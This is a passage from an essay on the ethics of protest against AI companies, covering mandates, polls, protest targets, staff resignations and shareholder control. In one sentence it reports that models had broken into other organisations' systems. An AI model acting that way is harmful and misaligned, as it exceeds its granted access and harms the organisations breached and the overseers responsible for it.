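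If these statements are sincere, the obstacle to regulation seems to be in government, which would make the companies a poor target for Aitchison's remedy. Protesters who suspect the companies of lobbying against their own public positions need evidence of the lobbying. Others doubt the warnings themselves. CBS News reported that some people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating the risks to help his business.

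A company that has said the state should restrain it cannot easily claim that its decision to carry on deserves the respect due to a public decision. Its managers can still answer that they asked for a law, which would also restrain their competitors, while protesters who chain the company's doors restrain only that company. This is a reasonable answer, because rivals that agree on the need to slow down may each be unwilling to go first. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) warned that putting the agreement into practice would be harder.

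### Nobody elected the protesters

If an AI company may not decide for everyone because it has no democratic mandate, neither may thirty protesters outside its door, who are self-appointed and cannot be voted out. Aitchison makes a similar argument against John Medearis, a theorist of radical democracy who thinks coercion is so common in politics that movements need no special justification for using it. Aitchison replies that corporations and rich individuals would then need no justification either, and activists would lose their reason for complaining about them.

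Protesters often answer that they are only preventing something, whereas the company is doing something to everyone. A delay can be undone, and the release of a dangerous system perhaps can't. This difference is real, but delay also harms people if AI does what its makers hope. Amodei has said that it could help to cure most cancers and prevent Alzheimer's disease. Someone who would have lived if a treatment had not arrived a year late did not vote for the blockade. Protesters can reasonably reply that these benefits are as speculative as the dangers. Both groups are then acting on forecasts without a mandate, so the lack of one doesn't decide between them.

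A better answer is that the protesters do not want to make the decision themselves. People who block a door to demand a public regulator, and who would go home if a legislature took the matter up and ruled against them, claim much less power than the company has. Markovits's distinction is useful here, even if Aitchison is right that it can be too restrictive, because protesters who force a reconsideration leave the outcome to others, while those who hold out for a particular outcome take the decision themselves.

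Aitchison also argues that protesters who coerce must leave the political order intact and must not become a source of domination themselves. They should give truthful reasons and answer to the people in whose name they act. He finds it easier to justify making a decision more burdensome than making it impossible, because people can still think about whether to go ahead. He rules out using fear. On his account, animal-rights activists may be justified in wrecking laboratory equipment but not in sending scientists threatening letters or visiting their homes. Many people would reject his view on wrecking equipment, which is in tension with the rights of the laboratory's owner. His objection to threats and home visits matters more for AI companies, because their researchers are easy to identify.

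Protesters against AI find it especially hard to answer to the people they claim to represent. The Flint strikers had elected committees and eventually a union with members. When a group claims to act for humanity, or for people not yet born, those people cannot replace its leaders. The group can publish its demands, meet its critics and listen to people who want AI, but these only partly substitute for accountability.

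### What a poll can authorise

Protesters without an electorate can still point to public opinion. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that, in a survey of 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said too fast, as did 54 per cent of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, too small to put the overall majority in doubt.

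Other polls also find that most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, but their other figures differ. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 per cent held this view in February, while 2 per cent said too slowly and 19 per cent about right. In the September survey, 27 per cent said about right. Much of that gap probably comes from the 16 per cent whom Pew recorded as not sure, a group that hardly appears in the September figures. YouGov (2026) found around the start of June that 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, twelve points above the September figure. Its May poll put the share of all Americans at 71 per cent. The results vary too much between polls to treat any one figure as exact to the percentage point.

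Such polls can refute the claims that a legislature's silence reflects a contented public and that protesters against AI companies are pushing a fringe opinion on everyone else. Slightly less than half the public supported the strikers at Flint, while a considerably larger share wants AI to slow down.

But a poll doesn't give anyone a mandate. An election gives named people limited powers for a fixed time, and voters can take those powers back. Someone who tells an interviewer that AI is moving too fast hasn't chosen a policy or anyone to carry it out. The 64 per cent may include people who want a ban and people who would be happy with a few more months of testing. About half of the same sample thought it highly important for the government to promote technological innovation, so some respondents must want both a slower pace and more innovation. A legislature would have to work out which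 trade-offs they would accept, which a blockade can't do.

In the survey, 39 per cent said that neither party would handle AI well, while 23 per cent preferred the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's performance on the issue. This resembles a problem Aitchison describes, in which voters can appear to endorse a policy, such as deregulating the labour market, when no major party offers an alternative. Distrust on this scale makes it more reasonable for protesters to doubt that the next election will settle the matter, but it does not give them the voters' authority. About eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, which is a job for officials whom voters can remove.

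## Which companies, sites and activities may protesters target?

Protesters who share most Americans' view that AI is moving too fast must still decide which company to obstruct, and where. Rawls treated such choices mainly as a matter of prudence and advised protesters not to provoke harsh retaliation. The philosopher Chong-Ming Lim thinks the choice of target can also be morally wrong. Critics often complain that a protest hit the wrong target, and in *The Legitimate Targets of Political Resistance* (2023), Lim tries to work out when they are right.

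### Home and Train

Lim bases his two main cases, Home and Train, on real protests. In Home, activists trespass at the house of a public official who planned and carried out a policy of separating immigrant children from their families. In Train, activists disrupt public transport at rush hour because the government is doing too little about climate change. Many people object to the choice of target in both cases.

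If protest is only a way of communicating, it is hard to explain what is wrong with a badly chosen target. Protesters could burden anybody whose inconvenience helped to spread the message, and a crowded train is an excellent place to reach the public. *Rethinking Resistance* (Lim 2020), an Oxford doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the argument, allows that the communicative view might be repaired by adding that protesters also want to seem sincere and civil, which a badly chosen target can undermine. But what seems sincere varies from place to place, so the repaired view might not give a principled answer about which targets are acceptable.

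Lim therefore considers protest as a form of defence. Many protesters want to stop or reduce an injustice, as do people who defend themselves or others from an attacker. For example, protesters who close a coal plant stop its pollution at once. Even a legal march can be defensive if it ends a group's exclusion from public debate.

Philosophers of self-defence hold that some people are liable to be targeted. Because of their part in an injustice, these people have lost the right to object to a proportionate burden that helps to stop it. Liability depends on how much a person contributed to the injustice and how far they chose to. The threshold for each can be low or high. If both are low, anyone who chose to contribute a little is liable, perhaps including people who drive to work. If both are high, only people who stand out as causes of the injustice are liable, and they may also have to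 deserve blame. Lim does not say where to set the thresholds, but he thinks the official in Home is liable and the passengers in Train ordinarily are not.

Protesters may burden a liable person only if the burden is proportionate to the injustice and no greater than necessary to stop or reduce it, and the action has a reasonable prospect of success.

### Interrupting the right activity

The activists in Home seem to have chosen their target well, yet the objection to invading someone's house remains. Lim explains this objection by asking what people lose when they become liable. Attackers don't lose all their rights, since a defender may restrain them but may not harvest their organs. Wrongdoers don't simply lose the right they violated either, since nobody may torture a torturer. Lim proposes that they lose control over the activities through which they cause the injustice. Others may interfere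 with those activities but not with the rest of the person's life. On this view, if the official made the policy at work, protesters may disrupt the work but not the official's dinner.

This requires a way to tell the causes of an injustice from its background conditions. Lim imagines a train that carries only people who work for badly polluting companies, and supposes that all of them are liable. They could not do their jobs without the train, but they also could not do them without breakfast, and neither seems a fair target. He lists several ways to make the distinction, including asking which activity makes the difference against a fixed background, and asking whether changing how or when the activity happens would change how or when the injustice happens. He leaves the choice between them to metaphysicians. This leaves a larger gap for companies than for officials, because so many of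 a company's activities are borderline.

Lim accepts that if the official lives alone and plans the policy at home, activists who trespass there are interrupting the right activity. The same reasoning seems to cover a chief executive who approves products at home. But the reasons for protecting a home still apply, and protesters can usually oppose the same decisions at an office, so a sit-in at the house would probably also be unnecessary.

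Lim calls a misdirected action pro tanto wrong, meaning that the bad choice of target always counts against it but other reasons may outweigh this. An emergency might justify stopping the trains, for example. Protesters who choose the right target may still act wrongly by doing too much damage. Lim concludes that a legal protest against the wrong people can be worse, in this one respect, than an illegal protest against the right ones.

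In his 2023 article, he does not say how the duty to obey the law, or respect for democratic decisions, limits the choice of target. He discusses people and activities as targets but not property, and he sets aside whether a protest's location can make it wrong.

Lim discusses illegal action and property in more detail in his doctoral work, though he assumes that protesters have already tried legal means. He argues that a thing is a legitimate target if someone needs it to bring about an injustice, compared with a baseline in which the injustice does not happen. A racist and brutal police officer's weapon is a legitimate target by this test, but the officer's furniture and food are not, because they don't explain the difference between the injustice happening and not happening.

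### From an official to a company

This applies to companies only if a company can be liable. Lai and Lim (2023) accept that it can in *Environmental Activism and the Fairness of Costs Argument for Uncivil Disobedience*, where they treat companies as entities that can have duties and responsibilities. This seems reasonable, since a company can make and change decisions through its managers. A company also has no private life, so the worry about Home mostly disappears.

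However, a shutdown also costs people such as hourly-paid cleaners their wages. They have not forfeited any rights, so their lost wages count in full when protesters judge whether the action is proportionate.

Lim's requirement also implies that not everything a company does is a legitimate target. On this view, people who object to the models Google DeepMind trains have no reason to disrupt Google Maps, even if money from other products helps pay for the training.

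The harder problem is that Lim's argument assumes the target is committing an injustice, and people disagree about whether AI companies are. For Lim, liability depends on the facts, whatever the protesters believe. If a model is harmless, building it does not make its developer liable, and a blockade wrongs the company even if the protesters are sincere and well informed. Protesters can reply that imposing a grave risk on people who have not accepted it is already an injustice, but this reply works only if the risk really is grave. Lim admits that he has no account of how to act under uncertainty, and suggests that a fuller theory might ask what protesters could reasonably believe about their target.

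### Comparing six sites

The best site for a protest depends on what the company has alledgedly done wrong. Some protesters object that AI companies are training models that endanger the public, and others object that the companies spend money to prevent regulation. Lim's test ranks the sites differently for these two complaints.

| Site | Tie to training a dangerous model | Tie to lobbying against regulation |
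|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Very close if the model trains there | None |
| Research site | Very close if staff there design or run the training | None |
| Headquarters | Close, because managers approve the training | Close, because managers approve the lobbying |
| Lobbying office | Indirect, through laws that might have restricted the training | Very close |
| Supplier | Close if training depends on its product, otherwise weak | Usually none |
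| Investor | Indirect, through money | Indirect, through money |

A data centre counts as a close target only if that building trains the model. Another may run finished products or store a hospital's records, and some do all of these things. Lim's thesis discusses a similar case, a police station whose officers abuse some residents and protect others. He counts the station as a legitimate target, but adds that the good it does may be a decisive reason to leave it alone. The risk to the hospital's patients could be such a reason here. Peaceful protesters would also struggle to interrupt the training by blocking the gate, since the computers can keep running with few people on site. They might delay the construction of a new data centre, but then they would have to show what the company planned to use it for.

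At a research site, protesters can interrupt the people who do the research, provided those people are in the building. In August 2026, demonstrators entered the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle (Bishop 2026, *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*). Whether a branch office is a good place to oppose dangerous models depends on whether its staff train models or do other work, such as selling subscriptions.

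Almost any complaint about a company has some connection to its headquarters, because managers approve nearly everything there. But a lobby sit-in mostly interrupts receptionists and visitors, who are causing no injustice, rather than managers' decisions. Lim's test, read strictly, therefore implies that the sit-in is misdirected. That seems too harsh on one of the mildest forms of disobedience. Protesters may be objecting partly to managers who ignore the people they put at risk, and a sit-in to request a meeting puts pressure on managers to stop ignoring them. This defence does not cover protesters who want to stop the training, since a lobby sit-in does not interrupt it.

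Lobbying offices suit a narrower complaint, about a company's political influence. In August 2026 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office, and some held signs reading "OpenAI bought my Senator", according to Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*. The site matched that accusation, but the students would have had a weaker case for choosing it if they had been protesting about the safety of a model.

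Suppliers and investors are further from the wrong than the company itself. Barristers at Radcliffe Chambers (2025) warned that direct action now reaches beyond the businesses whose activities protesters object to. Under Lim's distinction between causes and conditions, a caterer who feeds an AI company's engineers resembles the breakfast in his train example. A firm that sells the company specialised training chips is much closer to the wrong, because the company couldn't train the model without them. But the same chips may also train medical software, so they have both good and bad uses, like the police station.

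An investor who knowingly finances a dangerous training project bears some responsibility for it. Someone who owns a few shares through a pension fund probably made no real choice about the company. Pressing one investor also does little to stop the training if others would readily supply the same money.

### Who should bear the cost?

Protesters who avoid companies usually disrupt other people instead. In 2019 the climate group Extinction Rebellion occupied transport hubs in Melbourne, Adelaide and Canberra to press the government for better policies. Members of Frontline Action on Coal obstructed the Carmichael coal mine in Queensland by blocking freight trains and locking themselves to drill rigs. Aurizon, a contractor of the mining company Adani, sued five of the group's activists for A$375,000.

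Lai and Lim argue that the coal blockade was fairer. They start from Rawls's view that citizens should put up with some unjust laws, within limits, because even good procedures sometimes produce them. If that is fair, citizens should also put up with some disruption from people trying to correct those laws. But this reasoning suits injustices for which nobody in particular is responsible. When identifiable people or companies create an unfair arrangement, or keep profiting from it, they should bear the burden of ending it. So the passengers in Melbourne could fairly complain that they were suffering for somebody else's wrong, but Adani could not.

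Lai and Lim argue that the coal industry has far more influence over policy than an ordinary voter, partly through donations. This is their reply to the possible objection that citizens are responsible for the mine because a democratic state approved it. They add that a disrupted station may be full of schoolchildren, recent migrants and people who already avoid driving.

Lai and Lim also propose that protesters compare costs after discounting them by responsibility. Suppose a blockade costs a fully responsible company £100,000, while a protest on a railway costs 2,000 passengers £15 each, or £30,000. If the company's responsibility justifies discounting its loss by 80 per cent, the blockade counts as only £20,000, and protesters should prefer it. Lai and Lim classify actions like the coal blockade as uncivil, mainly because the activists meant to stop the work rather than persuade anyone.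 They conclude that protesters should sometimes choose uncivil action before civil disobedience, which reverses the usual advice. They defend this conclusion only on grounds of fairness and leave open whether other considerations would rule it out.

The argument is convincing about coal because the evidence that burning it causes harm is overwhelming. The case against AI companies is less certain. If there is only an even chance that the company is doing something wrong, its expected loss counts as £60,000, halfway between £20,000 and the full £100,000. The railway protest then costs less, although the passengers seem to have nothing to do with AI. Protesters who are this uncertain should look for a legal protest against the company, or one that causes smaller losses. Lai and Lim themselves deny that people who mistakenly think solar panels are an environmental hazard have a right to destroy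 solar farms. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases may think much the same about people who blockade an AI laboratory.

Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told New Hampshire Public Radio that it was only fair for protesters to bear some financial costs, particularly when they trespass. His position is partly compatible with Lai and Lim's, because protesters may choose the right company to target and still owe its cleaners their lost wages. If the protesters turn out to be wrong about the danger, they have a reason to compensate the company too.

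### If a rival carries on

Even if protesters choose the right company and site and stop the work, a competitor may build the same system. This seems to threaten the whole defensive argument, because a burden that prevents nothing is unnecessary and has no prospect of success.

Lim considers a similar difficulty. Stopping one killer may not stop a genocide, but it is not pointless, because each killing is a wrong worth preventing. Activists who occupy a runway to reduce air pollution may also make almost no difference to the pollution, but a single flight may not be wrong in itself. So the answer depends on whether each company's conduct is wrong on its own or only as part of what the whole industry does.

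A company cannot always excuse building a dangerous system by saying that others would go on without it. Suppose three companies are each building a system that has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. If protesters permanently close one company and the other two carry on as before, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent.

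But the other two companies may hire its engineers, win its customers and rush their work. If their systems then carry a 15 per cent risk each, the total becomes 1 − 0.85², or nearly 28 per cent, and the protesters have made everyone slightly less safe. The total stays the same if each rival's risk rises to about 14.6 per cent. An actual blockade lasts hours or days, so its direct effect would probably be tiny either way.

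Protesters may hope for an indirect effect instead. Lim's thesis allows for actions that do not stop an injustice by themselves but set off other events that do, for example by discouraging other wrongdoers. A blockade at one company might similarly lead its rivals to agree on a pause. Lim does not let protesters target just anyone for the sake of such effects, since that would bring back the problem with Train. Aiming for an indirect effect also makes a short protest easier to justify than a long one, because people can notice and respond to a protest without the company losing a week's work.

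Protesters can also press several developers together. In July 2026 they marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, *Photos*, 2026). A rally outside OpenAI in October was part of a nationwide protest for a freeze on rapid AI development (KQED, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*, 2026). A general freeze would also stop OpenAI's rivals, but OpenAI cannot grant one. It could promise to stop if its main competitors did the same. That would hurt a company much less than stopping alone, so refusing would be harder to excuse.

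Competition also makes suppliers more attractive targets. If several developers depend on the same chip maker, interrupting its work would slow all of them, while interrupting one research site would slow only its owner. Protesters would have a better chance of success by targeting the supplier, but it is further from the alleged wrong, and the interruption would also burden many customers who are not liable for that wrong.

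Disclosure creates a similar difficulty, because a company that publishes more about the dangers of its own models gives protesters more evidence against it. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that in November 2026 police arrested people who had blocked the front doors of Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock-market debut, in a protest that drew on the company's own warnings of catastrophe. A company that understands a danger and carries on is more responsible than one that doesn't understand it, so protesters can fairly hold such warnings against it. But a rival that tests less and publishes nothing may be creating an equal or greater danger. If protesters always target the most candid company, its competitors have a reason to disclose less, and the public will find it harder to tell which models are dangerous.

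Exempting candid companies would also be a mistake, since a company could then escape protest by publishing a frightening report and changing nothing. Protesters can avoid both problems by targeting companies for what they do, such as skipping safety tests or releasing a model that failed them. They can also protest against a company's refusal to publish test results. They would then need to show only that the public has a strong claim to see the results, not that the model is dangerous, and the company could meet the demand without waiting for its rivals.

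## Can protesters appeal to a company's staff and shareholders?

A company that refuses to publish its safety tests might relent if enough of its engineers or shareholders insisted, so protesters often hope to persuade them. Unlike the majority of citizens whom civil disobedience addresses in Rawls's account, staff and shareholders have money at stake, and nobody chose them to speak for the public. But some of them can act alone and immediately, which a voter cannot.

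### Acting without a majority

An engineer who decides a project is wrong can refuse to work on it, criticise it in public or resign. Suppose only forty people at a company know how to run its largest training jobs. If five of them refuse, the work may slow the same week, whereas five changed votes rarely decide an election.

Persuading staff also avoids most of the worry about vigilantes, because the decision stays with an engineer who was always free to make it. But protesters have to overcome the engineer's interest in keeping a job that may come with a visa or unvested shares.

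Shareholders can vote, sell or sue. They vote by share, so a fund with a million shares has as many votes as a million people with one share each. In the United States, most shareholder proposals are only advisory, even when they pass. Shareholders who sell pass their shares to buyers who probably care less about the protesters' cause. The company loses no money directly, though heavy selling may lower the share price. Shareholders who sue the directors usually have to do so on the company's behalf, and American judges rarely overrule a business decision that directors made honestly and on proper information.

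Many people own shares through a pension invested in an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a list. They cannot sell their shares in just one of those companies, and the fund's manager normally casts the votes. Protesters who appeal to shareholders are therefore mostly appealing to professional managers, who owe a duty to the savers.

### Sitting down in the boss's office

On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at company offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to protest against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In Sunnyvale they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business. Google suspended those who stayed and told them to leave, and that evening police arrested nine of them for trespass.

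Google fired 28 employees the day after the sit-ins and more the following week. No Tech for Apartheid, which had organised the sit-ins, counted about fifty in all. Some of those fired said they had taken no part, but Google insisted it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed was involved. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that Google was a business and not a place to debate politics, which amounts to denying that employees are a proper audience for this kind of appeal.

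Google kept the contract. Employees had more success in 2018, when thousands signed a letter against a Pentagon project that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let that contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, though it withdrew the promise in February 2025. The 2018 campaign broke no law, but it also involved far more people and took place when technology companies were competing hard for engineers, so it is difficult to tell how much the difference in tactics mattered.

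The protests at Microsoft are a better test because the company explained its decision. In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, the company said a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August the Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft announced a second review nine days later.

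The most confrontational protests came after that announcement. On 19 and 20 August, a group called No Azure for Apartheid set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, near Seattle, and police arrested about twenty people. On 26 August, seven people occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Smith said that two of them were current employees, and the others included former employees. Police arrested all seven. The next day, Microsoft fired the two employees, along with two more over the earlier protests.

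On 25 September, Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He thanked the Guardian, said the review had found evidence supporting parts of its report, and said Microsoft did not supply technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The protesters called the decision a victory but complained that it left the rest of Microsoft's work for the Israeli military in place.

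The occupation of Smith's office cannot have caused the review that led to this decision, which was already under way, but it may have made the matter harder for Microsoft to drop. Employees had been pressing the company for over a year, and Microsoft cited their concerns when it explained the first review. The newspaper's evidence came partly from leaked company documents and sources inside Microsoft. So insiders probably affected the outcome, most clearly through what they disclosed.

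Walzer defended workers who resist rules that a company imposes on them, but the protesters at Google and Microsoft were complaining mainly on behalf of Palestinians whom neither company employed. Their own grievance, which an outsider can't have, was that their employer was using their work for something they thought wrong. That grievance gives an employee a good reason to refuse the work but a weaker reason to occupy an office, because refusing already ends the employee's own part in the wrong.

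### Joining a union

Staff who fear dismissal can seek protection by acting together. In spring 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff wanted to join the Communication Workers Union. They objected that Google had withdrawn its promise on weapons and was doing work for Israel. DeepMind had perhaps 2,000 staff in Britain at the time, so this was a substantial minority.

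A British union needs recognition, as well as members, before an employer has to bargain with it. The company can grant recognition voluntarily, or a public body, the Central Arbitration Committee, can impose it if the union has enough support. Even then, the law requires the employer to negotiate only about pay, hours and holidays. Google could recognise a union at DeepMind and still refuse to discuss military customers with it.

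A strike would face a similar limit. British law protects strikers when their dispute is mainly about matters such as working conditions or job duties, so it probably wouldn't protect a strike to make Google drop a customer. It might protect the staff if they demanded a right to decline military work, since that concerns their duties. A union could also negotiate more than the law requires, because DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace. Unlike the Flint strikers, whose main demand was backed by a federal statute, DeepMind's staff would have to rely almost entirely on their value to the company.

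### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent about three years helping to train AI models, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had previously worked at OpenAI and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026) reports that he resigned because progress was speeding up and nobody had it under control. He had discussed the decision with many colleagues, who mostly agreed about the danger. He thought they stayed out of a kind of fatalism, believing the race would go on whatever they did.

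Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. He still held shares in OpenAI, so he was criticising that company as a former employee and part-owner.

Two senior colleagues backed him without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. In July more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow down automated AI development.

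Nolan attributes pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to these concerns. But the companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team and published his reasons about two weeks later, on 11 September. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that competition pushes every AI company to spend too little on safety. He was joining METR, an independent group that assesses AI systems, because he wanted outsiders to be able to see what the companies were doing. He also points out that companies could currently break competition law by agreeing among themselves to slow down. If he is right, managers may be unable to safely do what their staff ask, even if the staff persuade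 them.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI's method of finding and fixing problems after release guarantees failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety measures. The company had also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that the first reports did not link the dismissals to Robinson's resignation.

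The evidence does not support crediting these departures to the people who had been protesting outside the companies. Coxon and Benton explained their decisions at some length and did not mention protesters. Their reasons came from what they had seen at work and from recent incidents with AI systems. The only visible connection is that Coxon later joined a protest outside Anthropic.

The most direct appeal to staff came from Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI. On 8 October he published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admits that he once believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. He grants that staff have real reasons to stay, above all their access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks safety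 work inside the companies is not slowing the AI race enough, partly because it conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to release.

Bengio's letter breaks no law, but it resembles civil disobedience in appealing to the conscience of people who can act on it. It is also partly a job advertisement, since Bengio runs a non-profit laboratory, LawZero, and wants safety-minded researchers to join it or groups like it. This doesn't weaken his argument, and it removes one obstacle to leaving, because a researcher who resigns can continue to work on safety elsewhere.

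The staff most likely to follow advice to quit are the ones who worry most. The economist Albert Hirschman observed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that an organisation can lose its best critics when leaving is easy. Coxon told Booth that OpenAI already had many people who were there only for the money or had not thought about the stakes. If fifty cautious researchers leave such a company, the remaining staff will be less cautious on average. The departures help only if they also slow the work, warn the public or strengthen an outside body enough to make up for this. Coxon's post did reach the public, with more than 115 million views within two days, according to Axios.

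The July letter and the remarks by Hubinger and Marks matter more to protesters than any one resignation, because they show that many staff at an AI company already believe the danger is real. Protesters still need to convince them that somebody could do something about it, and blocking a door does not obviously help with that.

### A blocked door on flotation day

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters in Howard Street, San Francisco, that day, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). Around noon, dozens of them sat or stood in the doorway. Private guards could not persuade them to leave, and police made arrests at about 2:30 p.m. At least four people were handcuffed, including Guido Reichstadter, a founder of the protest group Stop AI.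 A police lieutenant said officers would give the four a ticket and a court date, then release them.

The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that some addressed this demand to Anthropic and other AI companies, while others wanted lawmakers to regulate the whole industry. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who was blocking the entrance, called the building a crime scene and said Anthropic was the company closest to achieving recursive self-improvement.

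The protesters did not ask shareholders for anything, although the date suggests that they had them in mind. A stock-market debut gets attention from investors and reporters who would pay none on an ordinary Thursday. But investors who bought shares in the offering had already committed their money, and most people trading that day were doing so remotely. The shares fell from $111.50 at the open to $97.17 at the close, but nothing links the fall to the blockade.

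The protest was better placed to reach staff. Many Anthropic employees own shares, so they could respond as engineers or as owners. Pho describes the flotation as creating a new crop of paper millionaires in San Francisco. Their new wealth may have made them harder to persuade, but it may also make it easier for some to resign on principle, since they no longer need a salary. Companies usually bar staff from selling their shares for some months after a flotation, so any such resignations would tend to come later.

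On the same day, protesters in New York tried to block the front door of the Nasdaq building in Times Square, and police arrested at least four. Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*, reports that the group Stop Funding Billionaires was mainly worried about people's savings. It argued that early investors and insiders could cash out, while workers' retirement money in index funds would be exposed to any losses. The New York protesters treated small shareholders as victims of the flotation, whereas the San Francisco protesters objected to a danger to everyone, whether or not they owned shares.

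### Who controls the votes?

Even shareholders who agreed with the protesters might not be able to do much. Anthropic, for example, is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. In 2023 it described an unusual arrangement called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect, in stages, a majority of the board. However, a large enough majority of the other shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' agreement.

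If Anthropic kept this structure when it went public, the trustees choose most of the directors and ordinary shareholders cannot. An appeal to justice is more likely to persuade the trustees than ordinary shareholders, because the trustees' job is to consider humanity's long-term benefit and they have no dividends to lose. There are also few trustees, and nobody outside the company elected them.

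In October 2025 OpenAI restructured into a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The foundation then owned about 26 per cent, slightly less than Microsoft, but it alone can appoint and remove directors. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, and in September 2026 Nolan reported that its planned flotation had slipped towards the following year. Protesters can't buy a few shares and speak at its annual meeting, so they have to address the foundation's board or a small number of large investors.

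Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders because Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns it. Alphabet's class A shares carry one vote each and its class C shares carry none. Its class B shares, which are not publicly traded, carry ten votes each, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of them. Together they hold just over half of the votes but only about an eighth of the company.

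Suppose a company's founders hold 51 per cent of the votes and oppose a proposal to publish safety tests. It would fail by 49 to 51 even if everyone else voted for it. If 40 per cent of the other votes support it, the official result is just under 20 per cent, which looks weak. Protesters can show what outside shareholders think by calculating the result without the founders' votes.

Microsoft gives every share one vote, so its investors have had more say. In 2025 more than sixty of them proposed that the company report on how well it prevents customers from using its technology to violate human rights, the issue that had brought protesters into Smith's office. The proposal did not pass.

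Shareholder lawsuits are slightly more promising at Anthropic than elsewhere. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how directors balance profit and public purpose if together they own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the first day's closing price, $2 million bought about 20,600 shares, which a few wealthy critics or former employees might own between them. They would probably lose, because the directors need only show that they made an informed decision that a sensible person could approve. Investors would also struggle to claim that Anthropic had hidden the danger, because, according to Pho, the company warned in its flotation documents that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

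### Is a warning about returns an appeal to justice?

Rawls's theory depends on an audience that responds to something other than its own advantage. Protesters who tell a fund manager that an AI company will face ruinous lawsuits are predicting a financial loss. The manager might believe them and sell the shares without caring about anyone the company harms. If an insurer agreed to cover the lawsuits, the manager would have no reason to avoid the shares.

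Protesters who threaten investors with a loss are further from appealing to justice than those who only predict one. For example, they might say they will keep closing a company's office until its shares fall. The threat could work equally well against a company that has done nothing wrong, and investors who gave in would learn nothing about whether the cause was just. Protesters who rely on a loss they cause themselves are bargaining, even if their cause is good.

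But a complaint about money can also be a complaint about injustice, as the savers' is if the New York protesters are right that insiders will profit while savers bear the losses. The protesters were asking the public to care about a wrong done to savers, and people can do that without owning shares.

Large funds are another exception, because they own a small part of almost everything. Imagine a fund with $10 billion in an AI company and $500 billion in other companies. A risky new model would raise the AI company's value by 10 per cent, earning the fund $1 billion. But the model also has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would halve the value of the fund's other holdings, an expected loss of $5 billion. The fund should oppose the model purely to protect its returns. A founder whose whole fortune is in the AI company would probably gain 10 per cent, with a small chance of losing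 everything, and might well proceed.

So the fund's interest can come close to the public's, but it leaves out harm that never affects anyone's profits, such as the deaths of people too poor to be customers. Protesters can use the financial argument to get a hearing, as long as they also give the reason that would hold even if that argument failed.

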